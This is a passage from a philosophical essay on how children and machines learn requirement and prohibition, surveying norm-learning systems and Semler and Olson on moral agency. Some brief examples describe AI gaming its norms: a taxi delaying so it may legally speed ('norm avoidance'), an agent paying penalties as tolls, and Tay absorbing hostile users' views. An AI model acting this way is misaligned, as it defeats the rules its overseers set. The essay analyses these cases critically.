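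Real children would be slower to settle on a rule, because adults sometimes scold them by mistake. Suppose that each child thinks one scolding in ten is a mistake, equally likely to fall on any of the 12 kinds of act. Each scolding for *doing* something then favours the narrow rule by 2.8 to 1, and each scolding for *letting* something happen favours the wide rule by 10 to 1. After three scoldings for doing something, a child favours the narrow rule by about 22 to 1. One scolding for letting something happen reduces this to about 2 to 1, and after a second she favours the wide rule by between 4 and 5 to 1. So two stern remarks about the baby could be enough to make Ana and Ben learn different rules, even if everything else in their upbringing was the same.

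This doesn't yet explain their views on the footbridge case. Ana's rule forbids both pushing the stranger and letting the five die. To conclude that pushing is required, she must also have learned that a smaller harm is acceptable when it prevents a larger one, perhaps from seeing adults praise someone who bruised a child's arm while pulling her out of the road. Ben objects to using a person as a mere means, so he needs a narrower rule than one against causing harm. He might have learned it if he was scolded most harshly as a child for using other children, say by standing on his sister to reach a shelf. Either of them could reach these views by the same method, provided that they could think of the relevant rules, because the size principle only helps them choose between hypotheses they already have.

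They might come to differ in other ways too. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir show that the same kind of inference can lead people to parochial rules, which apply only within their own group, if that is what the evidence fits. This requires no inborn tribal feeling. In experiments that Ayars and Nichols report in *Rational learners and metaethics*, people also used how far others agreed with a moral claim as evidence of whether it was true for everyone or only relative to something. If Ana and Ben each grew up among people who agreed with them about harm, both had some reason to think that there was one right answer and that they knew it.

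So on Nichols's account, Ana and Ben can have the same concept of prohibition even though they have different evidence about which actions are forbidden.

### Who supplies the blank

The learners in these models already know that something is a violation. In the experiments, participants see a sample violation and have to work out the rule. In the calculation above, Ana and Ben learn from each scolding that what they did was forbidden. They use the size principle to work out which acts belong together, and could use it just as well to learn the meaning of "dog". A learner who took "violation" to mean "thing that makes mother cross" could do the same calculation and get the same answer. Nichols's model explains how children find out which acts are forbidden, but not how they acquire the concept of being forbidden, which Fodor would say they must already have had.

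Cummins agrees, at least about the basic distinction between what is so and what must be so. Besides the experiments with children, she cites evidence from apes and monkeys, which live in dominance hierarchies and risk attack or exile if they do things their rank does not permit. Observers saw a male chimpanzee end a long alliance with a dominant male who had increasingly refused to support him. Cummins also mentions a businessman who made disastrous personal and financial decisions after damage to the front of his brain, though he had regained his other intellectual abilities.

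None of this is very strong evidence for an inborn concept. An animal can learn what provokes a more powerful one without any idea that it is forbidden. The businessman's case shows that part of the adult brain matters especially for social judgement, but not that this ability is inborn, since brain damage can also take away the ability to read, which everyone has to learn. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak, whose theory Cummins rejects, think that people learn general patterns for permissions and obligations by encountering many of them. Cummins replies that three-year-olds are too young to have done this. But a three-year-old has heard "no" a great many times, and has probably spent more of her life being told what to do than testing hypotheses. Cummins herself allows that the theory would fit the evidence better if children were born with a readiness to notice deontic situations, which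 is much less than having an inborn concept.

On the rival view, children learn the concept from protest and correction. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* traces it to emotional engagement, wordless agreement and conversation, beginning in the first year of life. On this account, the concept starts as a practical skill, and children only later understand norms as rules. The order in which children's responses appear in Rakoczy and colleagues' experiments fits this quite well. At two, children tell Max which stick to take, and at three they tell him that it doesn't go like that. They may begin by repeating what adults say to them, much as Carey's children recite the number words, and only gradually use it to govern what they and others do.

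The difficulty for this view is explaining why correction teaches a child that she *mustn't* do something, and not merely that people will stop her. Fear of punishment would explain why she stops throwing cups, but not why she corrects Max, whose mistakes don't harm her. Children who correct others and accept correction themselves are closer to treating a rule as a shared standard than to obeying a gunman. But they may do so only because they are born disposed to imitate, to want others to do as they do, and to mind disapproval. If so, the learned concept depends on inborn feelings, which is the modest view that nativism's critics can accept.

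Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when they are surprised. The infants were surprised when a group disapproved of someone who behaved like everyone else, or approved of someone who behaved differently. They apparently expect conformity to bring approval before they can talk or protest. But they could expect this without thinking that anyone ought to conform, and they may have learned it from the smiles and frowns they had already seen. Every child in these experiments had both human feelings and a history of correction, so even studies of infants can't show which of them matters, and it would be unethical to raise a child without one of them to find out.

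## How a machine can learn what a community requires and forbids

An engineer can decide exactly what a machine starts with, which nobody can do with a child. If a machine learns what a community forbids, we can look at its program to see which deontic notions the engineer supplied and which ones, if any, the machine acquired.

Suppose a robot working in a café observes that most customers put milk in their coffee and most queue. If it just copies what most people do, it will learn to do both, but it will have no way to record that queueing is a norm and taking milk is only a common preference.

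### More than a habit

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in some context, which enough people in the community follow and enough demand that others follow. Customers demand that others queue but not that they take milk, so only queuing can be a norm. To represent this norm, a robot has to know that both conditions hold, and to comply with it, the robot has to queue because they hold. A robot that stood in line only because a barrier blocked every other way to the counter would not be complying.

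Violating a norm often leads to a penalty, but Malle and colleagues leave penalties out of their definition of a norm, because a community might never have needed any. Norms defined this way resemble the social rules in Hart's account of obligation, so a robot that learns them learns what the people around it require and forbid, but not whether those people are right.

Most norms also apply only in particular settings. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene. Malle and colleagues suggest treating requirement as a relation between an act and a context, because the more obvious conditional form, "if the context is C, then A is required", causes trouble in deontic logic, as Chisholm's puzzle shows.

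Demands also vary in strength. In the researchers' preliminary work, people largely agreed on how to rank English expressions for them, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues put all of these on one scale, where 0 means forbidden, 0.5 means optional and 1 means required. When two norms conflict, a robot can use the scale to tell which violation is less serious.

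A single number can mislead, though. Suppose half a town says that shops must open on Sundays and the other half says that they must not. The average is 0.5, the value for an optional act, although nobody thinks that opening is optional. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to put a range of uncertainty around each number, which would help. The divided town would then get a wide range around 0.5, and a town that left the matter to shopkeepers would get a narrow one. Like standard deontic logic, the scale also can't distinguish a heroic act from any other optional one, since both get 0.5.

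### From a sentence to a norm

The most direct way to teach a robot a norm is to tell it. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a system that learns from sentences such as "Do not eat on the bus." It works in five steps:

1. A parser translates the sentence into logical notation, which describes an eating event on a bus and places it inside a negation.
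2. Hand-written rules search the notation for a status, a behaviour and a place. A negated command gives the status "forbidden". The rules accept only human actions and states as behaviour, so in "You can run in the park" they exclude the sense in which water runs.
3. The system stores the results in a norm frame, a record with slots for the context, the behaviour, its status and how often people do it.
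4. If there is already a frame for eating on the bus, the system adds the sentence to the evidence in that frame.
5. It combines all the evidence and updates its degree of belief in each status.

The slot for frequency matters because people often do what they forbid. "People sometimes steal" goes in this slot and "You should not steal" goes in another, so the two don't conflict. On Malle and colleagues' definition, a rule that hardly anyone follows is not a norm, even if everyone demands it. Olson and Forbus drop the requirement that people follow the rule, since most people think cheating is forbidden even though it is common.

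Their system uses the three statuses of standard deontic logic, which they call obligatory, optional and impermissible. It also has two broader statuses. An act is permissible if it is obligatory or optional, and omissible if it is optional or impermissible.

A short list connects these statuses to English. "Must", "should", "ought to" and plain commands all mean required, and their negations mean forbidden. The system therefore can't represent degrees of demand, and "You should not wear brown shoes with that suit" would get the same status as "You must not steal". "Can" and "may" mean optional, on the grounds that a speaker who thought an act was required would have said so. In a question such as "Can I eat here?", though, Olson and Forbus take "can" to mean permissible, because the person asking only wants to know that eating isn't forbidden. The system is given these meanings, which children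 take years to learn.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that stated a norm or a frequency and 135 that stated neither, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It built a frame for every sentence in the first group and wrongly built one for four in the second. After training, it answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But the researchers had written or simplified the training sentences themselves and made sure the sentences covered every pattern in the rules. The results show that the steps work together, but they don't show that the system could follow an ordinary conversation.

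### Two speakers and one set of statuses

Speakers sometimes contradict each other, so the system needs a way to combine conflicting evidence. Olson and Forbus use Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. Each statement assigns an amount of belief, called its mass, to one status. The rest goes to the whole set of statuses and counts neither for nor against any of them.

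Suppose a robot asks about the footbridge. Ben says that pushing is forbidden, and the robot gives his statement a mass of 0.6, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. Ana says that pushing is required, and the robot gives hers 0.7, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each of Ben's masses by each of Ana's, and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common:

| | Ana: required (0.7) | Ana: uncommitted (0.3) |
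|---|---|---|
| **Ben: forbidden (0.6)** | nothing in common, 0.42 | forbidden, 0.18 |
| **Ben: uncommitted (0.4)** | required, 0.28 | undecided, 0.12 |

No act can be both required and forbidden in this system, so the 0.42 measures the conflict between the speakers. The rule discards it and divides everything else by what remains, which is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58:

- forbidden: 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31
- required: 0.28 / 0.58 ≈ 0.48
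- undecided: 0.12 / 0.58 ≈ 0.21

The undecided part could still go to any status, so the robot's support for "required" lies between 0.48 and 0.69, and its support for "forbidden" lies between 0.31 and 0.52.

This calculation treats Ana and Ben as giving different answers to one question. The word list fixes in advance that they mean the same thing by their words, so the robot doesn't discover it. The set of statuses also assumes the consistency principle, so the robot could not record a tragic conflict of duties.

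In practice, Olson and Forbus give every instruction a mass of 0.9 and leave 0.1 uncommitted, because trust is never complete. They describe a robot that hears five opinions about eating on the bus. Applying Dempster's rule after each one gives these values:

| After hearing | Required | Optional | Forbidden | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the driver: "You may" | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| a friend: "You should not" | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
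| another friend: "Do not" | 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| a stranger: "You should" | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| a sign: "You can" | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | under 0.01 |

The system counts a status as believed when the midpoint of its range is at least 0.9. So the robot first believes that eating on the bus is optional, then, after hearing from both friends, that it is forbidden. After reading the sign, it has no settled belief. By then the undecided share is almost zero, even though the evidence is evenly split between "optional" and "forbidden", because that share measures how little the robot has heard, not how much the speakers disagree.

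Dempster's rule can also give strange results. Suppose Ana gives 0.9 to "required" and 0.1 to "optional", Ben gives 0.9 to "forbidden" and 0.1 to "optional", and neither leaves anything uncommitted. "Optional" is the only status they both support, so the rule gives it a value of 1, even though both think it very unlikely that pushing is optional. This can't happen in Olson and Forbus's system, where each speaker supports one status and always leaves something uncommitted. Olson (2025) later used a modified rule in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, which also accounts for how reliable and how ambiguous speakers are.

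Olson and Forbus admit that their system can't criticise what it learns. If enough people taught it an outdated rule about how women should behave, it would accept the rule. Olson therefore added a moral reasoner, which is meant to make it safer for a machine to adopt people's norms. But such a reasoner needs moral principles, and Ana and Ben would probably choose different ones.

### What behaviour and sanctions reveal

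People rarely state their norms, so a robot also has to learn from what they do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists three kinds of evidence besides instruction: people's behaviour, its benefits and drawbacks, and how others react to it. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only queueing is a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everyone would rather order at once. Prohibitions are harder to detect because someone who complies with one usually does nothing an observer could notice.

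Other people's disapproval is clearer evidence, and its intensity suggests how strong the demand is. But people rarely praise one another for queueing, so a robot that relied on reactions would have trouble learning requirements. It would learn a prohibition only when someone broke it, and violations are rarest in well-behaved communities, where one would most want to train a robot. These limits apply to the 2013 work of Savarimuthu and colleagues, who identified norms from sanctions in simulated societies.

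Malle and colleagues have a more basic objection to most methods that learn from behaviour or rewards. These methods teach a machine which action is best in a situation, but not whether it is best because of a norm, a habit or convenience. People walk upright, for example, because of their anatomy, not because a norm requires it. A machine that stored only the best action also couldn't detect a conflict between two norms, because it would have no record of either. A few researchers, including Kasenberg and Scheutz, have built systems that do learn explicit norms from behaviour.

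### Inferring a rule from apples nobody takes

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, also make their learner represent norms explicitly. Their simulated agents live beside a river and collect apples, which grow back more slowly as the river becomes polluted. A prohibition consists of a type of action and a result it must not have, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, an agent with the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

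The researchers wrote out 68 possible norms of these two kinds, and the learner had to work out which were in force by watching three experienced agents. The learner assumed that all three knew the norms and otherwise did whatever brought them the most reward. If an agent walked past apples it would normally have taken, that was evidence of a prohibition. The learner can therefore detect compliance with a prohibition if it can calculate what the agent would otherwise have done.

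It updates its belief in each norm using Bayes' rule:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose that an agent leaves a neighbour's apples alone 90% of the time if there is a norm against taking them, but only 20% of the time if there isn't. Each time a learner sees the agent leave them, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 4.5. If the learner first gives the norm a probability of 1 in 20, this rises to about 0.83 after three such observations and 0.96 after four. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned at 0.95. As with the size principle, a rule gains support by making the observations more probable.

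When five norms were in force, the learner identified 83% of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that don't represent rules explicitly can need millions. But only 32% of the norms it inferred were real. For example, the cleaners never let more than 55% of the river get dirty, so the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when it was dirtier than that. It also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the learner took these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist, which a person who saw them struggling to pay would not do.

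The designers supplied the forms of obligation and prohibition, the list of candidate norms and a negative reward for violating any norm the learner believed in. The learner acquired only beliefs about which candidates were in force. No agent in the experiments punished another or demanded anything of it, so the learner had evidence for the first of Malle and colleagues' conditions but not the second. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that sanctions could be added and would give the agents both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it.

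The learner also assumes that everyone follows the same norms. This makes learning much easier, but the learner would do badly in a town where half the people acted like Ana and half like Ben, because neither a rule requiring pushing nor a rule forbidding it would fit everyone's behaviour. Olson and Forbus's system could at least record that its teachers disagreed.

In another experiment, three learners started with no norms. They watched one another, tried out possible ones and converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

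### Keeping violations apart from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The simplest way to teach it a norm is to subtract reward for violations. But a large enough reward can then outweigh the penalty, so a prohibition becomes just another factor to weigh. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, avoids this by having the program learn each action's expected reward and expected number of violations separately. The program first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward among them.

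In one of Alcaraz's examples, a self-driving taxi is near a waiting customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 to a nearby parking space, and would do so even if the reward for stopping were raised to a million. This captures part of the difference between a forbidden act and one that is merely worse than another. But the taxi minimises its total number of violations, so it would commit one now to avoid two later. It treats its own violations somewhat as Ana treats deaths, whereas Ben would say that a prohibition rules out the first violation too.

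Alcaraz also offers a version with a margin of tolerance. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, and another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. The strict program chooses the first. With a margin of 0.3, the program chooses the second, because it picks the action with the highest reward among those within the margin.

A separate part of the program, the judge, determines what counts as a violation. Exceptions make this difficult. Neufeld, whose earlier work Alcaraz builds on, gives the example of a rule against proceeding at a red light, with an exception for turning right when it is safe. To apply this rule, a program needs a definition of proceeding that includes turning right, and criteria for what counts as safe. Neufeld used a theorem prover to derive which actions were forbidden, and penalized the program for choosing them.

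Alcaraz's judge instead weighs the arguments of different parties. In one example, the law forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company objects that the vehicle is a taxi, which would normally exempt it. The police reply that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's objection, so the prohibition applies. The parties can therefore disagree about exceptions without first agreeing on a single set of rules. As in Olson and Forbus's system, though, they can disagree only in terms of statuses that the designer has fixed.

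Alcaraz tested the program on a ten-by-ten grid with three norms, against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. In training runs of two million steps, it quickly learned to avoid violations while earning close to the highest possible reward. The designer supplied the concepts of obligation, prohibition and permission, as well as the norms and the parties' arguments. The taxi learned two sets of expectations. After training, its owner can remove the judge, and the taxi will still avoid stopping on the road, although it no longer contains any statement of the rule or the reasons for it. After an accident, investigators can reconnect the judge to find out which norms applied.

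Alcaraz also developed a way to learn exceptions from data about behaviour, but someone still has to supply the norm itself. Exceptions also create a danger that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If a taxi may speed when its passenger is late, it could learn to drive slowly until the passenger is late and then speed. It would have no recorded violations, but most people would say it had cheated.

### Leaving the norm in English

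Olson and Forbus's rules work only for the kinds of sentence that someone has written a rule for. A large language model, which learns to produce text from a vast number of examples, can take almost any sentence as input. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using one to judge whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary English, to translate legal documents into formal rules, or to supply the starting probabilities for a learner like theirs, though their experiments did not include one. Alcaraz suggests that a language model could turn images or text into facts for the judge.

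In the first of these uses, the norm stays in English, and nobody gives the model a list of statuses or tells it how they are related. One would therefore have to check whether its answers distinguish "required", "permitted" and "forbidden". Negated rules are a good test. "You need not leave your bag at the desk" permits visitors to keep their bags, while "You must not leave your bag at the desk" requires them to. The rules should also be invented, like those of daxing, because a model might answer a question about stealing correctly just by repeating what people usually say about it.

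A test of whether a model has learned requirement and prohibition should ask both "Is this act required?" and "Is it forbidden not to do it?" about the same act, and count how often the answers agree. The two questions always have the same correct answer, but measuring accuracy on each one separately would not show how often the model contradicts itself. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes on the two are unrelated, it will contradict itself in 18% of cases.

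## Whether such a machine has the concept of prohibition

A machine that never contradicted itself about "required" and "forbidden" would have learned how the two words are logically related. But it might still use them as the Martians use "thgir", to record something about humans that doesn't affect what it does. To decide whether it has the concept of prohibition, we need to know what else it does with the word "forbidden".

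Suppose a town forbids people and machines to cut across private gardens. It also forbids visitors from the next valley to sit on the benches in the square. Four robots work there:

- The labeller reads descriptions of acts and marks each one as required, optional or forbidden, as the townspeople would. It does nothing else.
- The payer delivers parcels. It loses 5 points whenever it crosses a garden, and it crosses if the short cut gains it more than that.
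- The abstainer also delivers parcels, but never does anything it labels forbidden, however long the detour.
- The critic keeps off the gardens, reproaches people who cross them, and drops the complaint if they had mistaken the garden for a public path. It also argues that the rule about benches is wrong, because the rule humiliates visitors and protects nobody.

### What each robot does with the word

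The accounts of shared concepts in terms of reference, role and agreed principles give three tests, with these results:

| | What its label tracks | Role in decision and blame | Agreed principles, such as the ban on torture for amusement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeller** | what the town calls forbidden | none | accepts them while the town does |
| **Payer** | what costs it points | one cost among others | accepts them while the penalties last |
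| **Abstainer** | what the town calls forbidden | rules out its own acts | accepts them while the town does |
| **Critic** | perhaps what is forbidden | rules out its own acts and blames others for theirs | keeps them if the town gives them up |

If the town began to call whistling forbidden, the labeller would too, regardless of how whistling affected anyone. On a causal theory of reference, its label therefore seems to refer to the property of being called forbidden in this town. One could answer that the labeller defers to the townspeople, as most of us defer to chemists about water, so its word refers to whatever theirs does. But people who defer to chemists understand that chemists can be wrong, and the labeller can't represent the town as wrong. Even if its label did refer to the right property, the labeller would be no better off than the Martians.

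The payer treats the penalty for crossing a garden as a toll. Like the gunman's victim, it has only a motive to comply. People also do what they think is forbidden when they have enough to gain, but they usually think they have something to apologise for. The payer has nothing further to make up for once it has lost its 5 points. If the penalty were 5,000 points, it might never cross a garden, and an observer could tell it apart from the abstainer only by offering a large enough gain for crossing.

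The abstainer does well on the decision-making part of the role, because it rules out every act it labels forbidden. But it avoids gardens just as it avoids stairs it can't climb. When a child tramples someone's roses, the abstainer rolls past, and whether the child trampled them on purpose or fell into them makes no difference to what it does. Carl, the amoralist, is the reverse case. He can say who deserves blame for pushing the stranger, but would do it himself for ten pounds. Carl and the abstainer each seem to have part of the concept.

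Agreed principles are harder to test for than they look. Suppose we ask the labeller whether torture would still be forbidden if everyone in town approved of it. The townspeople would say yes, so the labeller gives the same answer. That answer would change only if the townspeople actually came to approve of torture. To test this, we would have to change what the labeller learns from and see whether its labels change too.

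The critic passes all three tests fairly well, as long as its reproaches aren't prerecorded. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong gave the example of a simple chatbot that sometimes says "murder is wrong". Someone who examined its program would find no conditions under which it takes the sentence to be true. To pass, the critic must base its complaints on what it believes people did and knew, and be able to make them about rules it hasn't encountered before.

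### An "ought" that robots can't inspect

The commenter was replying to *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a post in which Will Sawin argued that no definition can reduce claims about what we should do to claims about the physical world. Sawin was answering Luke Muehlhauser, who was writing a series of posts on metaethics. After the two talked by telephone in 2011, Muehlhauser used an imaginary species of robots to explain their discussion.

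Each robot has some moral starting points, such as "causing physical pain in infants is forbidden", and ordinary beliefs, such as that cutting an infant's fingers causes pain. It also has an "ought function", a set of purely logical rules relating normative concepts to one another. One of these rules is that nothing is both permissible and forbidden. Other rules connect the results to the robot's motors, so that it does what it labels obligatory and avoids what it labels forbidden. The robots can't read their own code, so they can only guess at the function from what they find themselves doing and saying.

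On Sawin's reading, "ought" gets its meaning from the function and the function's role in producing behaviour. The function contains no physical facts, so no description of the physical world gives the meaning of "ought". Muehlhauser accepted this as one use of the word, but thought people could also usefully let "ought" stand for the function together with some claim about the world. A robot might then use "ought" to mean "produces well-being in conscious creatures", and an ought claim would be a claim about logic and physics. The two agreed that they differed only about which use was more convenient.

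The choice matters more if two robots have the same function but different starting points, such as Ana's moral view for one and Ben's for the other. On Sawin's reading, they mean the same thing by "ought" and disagree about the footbridge. If "ought" also includes each robot's starting points, they are talking about different things. Someone objected in the comments that a deontologist and a consequentialist on the board of an AI institute would then have nothing to argue about when they discussed which kind of AI to build. Muehlhauser replied that two people can define "should" differently while the mental processes behind the word are the same, in which case they may really disagree.

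Asking a machine to define "forbidden" is a poor test of what it means by the word, because it may have the same trouble describing its own ought function as people have describing theirs. Sawin's post describes an AI that wants to know what Bob means by "water". The AI could rely on the principle that something is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide that it is when given all the time and intelligence he wanted. This may be true, but it can't be Bob's definition. To use it, he would have to ask what he would decide, which depends on what he would decide, and so on without end. In the same way, "forbidden" can't mean "what my ought function would label forbidden" to a robot that uses the function to work out what is forbidden.

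Logical rules alone are not enough for Sawin's reading, because a chess program could contain rules of the same kind. The reading must also depend on how the rules are linked to the motors, and as Muehlhauser describes them, his robots are all abstainers. Sawin put less weight on these rules than on the process that derives particular moral beliefs from general ones. It is also unclear what counts as part of the function. If a fault sometimes makes a robot avoid red doors, we need a reason to call this an error rather than part of what "ought" means for the robot.

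### Guilt that nobody feels

Even if the critic does everything a person does with the word "forbidden", it may feel nothing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that this need not stop it from having moral concepts. She is concerned with phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be in its mental states. She imagines engineers who can give a robot any ability except this one, and asks whether they could still build a moral agent. It would need four capacities:

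- It must be able to act on beliefs, desires and intentions.
- It must possess moral concepts.
- It must respond to moral reasons, which means noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and changing its decisions when they change.
- It must have moral understanding, so that it can explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to similar cases.

For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it appropriately and accurately, which she thinks may be quite demanding. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, a robot that can think "crossing gardens is forbidden" and "whistling is permitted" should be able to think that whistling is forbidden. Semler adds that a being with moral concepts should at least be able to distinguish moral norms from conventional ones.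 None of this seems to require feeling. People can partly grasp even the concept of *pain* from outside, as when they think about someone else's pain. A robot could know that people want their pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno holds that having the concept requires feeling. In his view, people use "morally wrong" correctly only if they have learned to tell when certain emotions are called for. He compares *wrong* with *red*. A blind woman with a device that detects the frequency of light could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about red. But she would not grasp why some colours seem calm and others tiring, because that depends on how the colours look.

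Semler gives three replies. First, denying that the blind woman has the concept *red* because she misses some inferences sets too strict a standard. Second, she could learn those inferences in other ways, such as by studying what colours do to the brain. Third, nobody has shown that a being without feelings must misuse "wrong". A philosophical zombie, an imaginary human duplicate that functions exactly as we do but has no experience, would use the word just as we do.

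The first two replies are convincing. The third assumes that using a concept as we do is enough for having it, which is part of what Rodogno's side disputes. The zombie also has states that do everything guilt and resentment do, so after harming someone it is disposed to make amends and to avoid doing it again, but the critic has such states only if its engineers supply them. A robot that scolded people for crossing gardens, but didn't change its plans after driving over the roses itself, would lack these dispositions as well as the feelings.

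We should therefore separate what guilt does from what it feels like. Rodogno's claim and the accounts of wrongness in terms of fitting guilt give good reason to think the critic must know when guilt and resentment are called for. It is less clear that the critic must feel them. Carl knows when blame is fitting without feeling any, and the townspeople could rely on the critic's complaints whether or not making them felt like anything to the critic.

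The philosopher Carissa Véliz offers a more modest version of the opposing view. She thinks a moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that a little experience doesn't seem to be what gives people moral understanding. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression, and people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. This casts doubt on Véliz's view but doesn't refute it, since everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She also accepts that her argument won't persuade people who think moral responsibility depends on felt emotions. They could agree that the critic has the concept of prohibition but deny that it makes sense to blame the critic.

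### When the whole town is wrong

The critic can also reject the rule about benches, which the other robots cannot do. A machine that learns only from its community will accept that rule along with the rest. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, illustrates the danger with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, and within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also said that it loved feminism. Microsoft withdrew it the same day. Olson says that even if better teachers had taught Tay only true moral beliefs, it would have held them by luck, because it would have believed the opposite if taught that instead.

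Olson calls the task of escaping this dependence the norm grounding problem. The machine starts with a norm that it accepts only because of what people say and do. It has to find a justification that leads from this norm to a moral first principle, or to another norm it has already justified in this way. Olson proposes building in some very abstract first principles. The machine still learns customs from its neighbours, but it checks them against these principles.

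Suppose we give the abstainer the principle that harming people is forbidden. It learns from experience that keeping visitors off the benches humiliates them and that humiliation is a harm, so it concludes that the town is wrong to keep them off. If the town also expects people to wear hats at the market, the abstainer finds no justification for this rule in the principle and treats it as a local custom. So the remedy does what Olson wants in a simple case.

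Olson also proposes a way to test this, but doesn't run the test. Researchers would first train a machine on acts with correct labels, then train it on the same acts with the labels reversed and false exceptions added, such as one that permits people to harm others in a coffee shop. A machine with moral first principles should still label moral violations as forbidden but change its labels for conventional ones. The labeller would change its labels for both, a difference that questions about an imaginary town couldn't reveal.

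However, a hostile teacher could get round the principle by lying about the facts without changing the labels. Olson keeps the two kinds of learning separate and lets the machine base its beliefs about causes on data. If the town taught it that visitors enjoy standing, or that humiliation does them no harm, it would accept the rule about benches and still believe that harm is forbidden. It could also mistake a custom for a moral rule. If people in Bhubaneswar taught it that eating chicken could harm a dead father's soul, it would find a justification for their rule.

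Choosing the principles is also difficult. If Ana and Ben each built a robot on their own principles, both robots could resist every attempt to corrupt them and still disagree forever about the footbridge. Olson's test rewards a machine for agreeing with the researchers' original labels and keeping to them, so if the researchers were wrong, the machine that held most firmly to their mistakes could get the best score. Olson considers the objection that built-in principles merely give the engineers' opinions a higher status than the neighbours'. He replies that abstract principles depend less on any particular society, but he takes the objection seriously and thinks researchers should look for a more independent kind of moral reasoning.

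The objection doesn't show that a machine with built-in principles lacks the concept of prohibition. Every human being also starts with some principles, and people who refuse to give one up may understand it perfectly well. But Ana gave up her childhood belief that lying was always forbidden, whereas Olson wants his machine to be unable to override its first principles. Such a machine could conclude that its neighbours were wrong, but it could never conclude that its engineers had chosen the wrong first principles. The critic would be more like us if it could question a first principle that conflicted with several others, though it would then be easier to corrupt.

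### Reward is not requirement

The payer's 5 points are a common way to teach a machine to avoid an act. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain why such a number can't be a prohibition. Rewards come in degrees, so they can represent how good or bad an act is, or perhaps how strong a reason is, but an act can't be slightly forbidden. (Malle and colleagues' scale from "forbidden" to "required" grades how strongly people demand something.) In reinforcement learning, the things most naturally called required or forbidden are acts in particular situations, and policies, which specify what the machine does in every situation. An act is right, relative to a reward function, if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward in the long run.

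Suppose a short cut through a garden is worth 8 points to the penalized machine, and the penalty for crossing is 5 points. Crossing then earns 3 points and going round earns nothing, so the best policy is to cross. Judged by the machine's rewards, crossing is the right thing to do, and nothing in its program represents the act as wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik think that morality needs a separate reward function. If crossing scores −5 on that function and going round scores 0, we can say that the machine did what was best for itself but morally wrong.

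Knoks and Slavkovik find the same confusion in a version of Pac-Man by Noothigattu and colleagues, who wanted the program to do well without eating ghosts. The program switches between a policy that pursues points and one that imitates players who leave ghosts alone. A setting controls the trade-off between scoring more and eating fewer ghosts. But the second policy's rewards also include ordinary game rewards, such as those for eating dots. They conclude that nothing in the program represents morality separately, so there is no principled basis for calling any of its moves morally wrong.

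A separate function isn't enough to make a machine's judgements sensible. In a deliberately odd example by Abel and colleagues, the true moral function gives either 1 point for baking people a cake or 3 points for killing them, and the machine isn't told which. Its best policy is to ask, and then do whichever it is told is right. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the answer is "kill", killing becomes the right act. Like the labeller, the machine has no agreed principle that would give it a reason to doubt the answer.

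Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come closer to what Knoks and Slavkovik want. Their machine has several reward functions, one for each value, in a strict order. It does as well as it can on the most important value before considering the next. This allows for different kinds of moral reason, but the order is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to have dinner with a friend, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The order may also place the machine's own goals above some moral values, in which case the machine will sometimes sacrifice those values to achieve its goals.

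Knoks and Slavkovik's own proposal favours Ana's strict view of what is optional. If an act is morally right only when it belongs to the morally best policy, a machine is required to do the best it can. To represent Ben's view, the machine would also need a line above which acts are good enough. The rewards don't determine where to draw that line, which is a moral question.

### Our concepts or others

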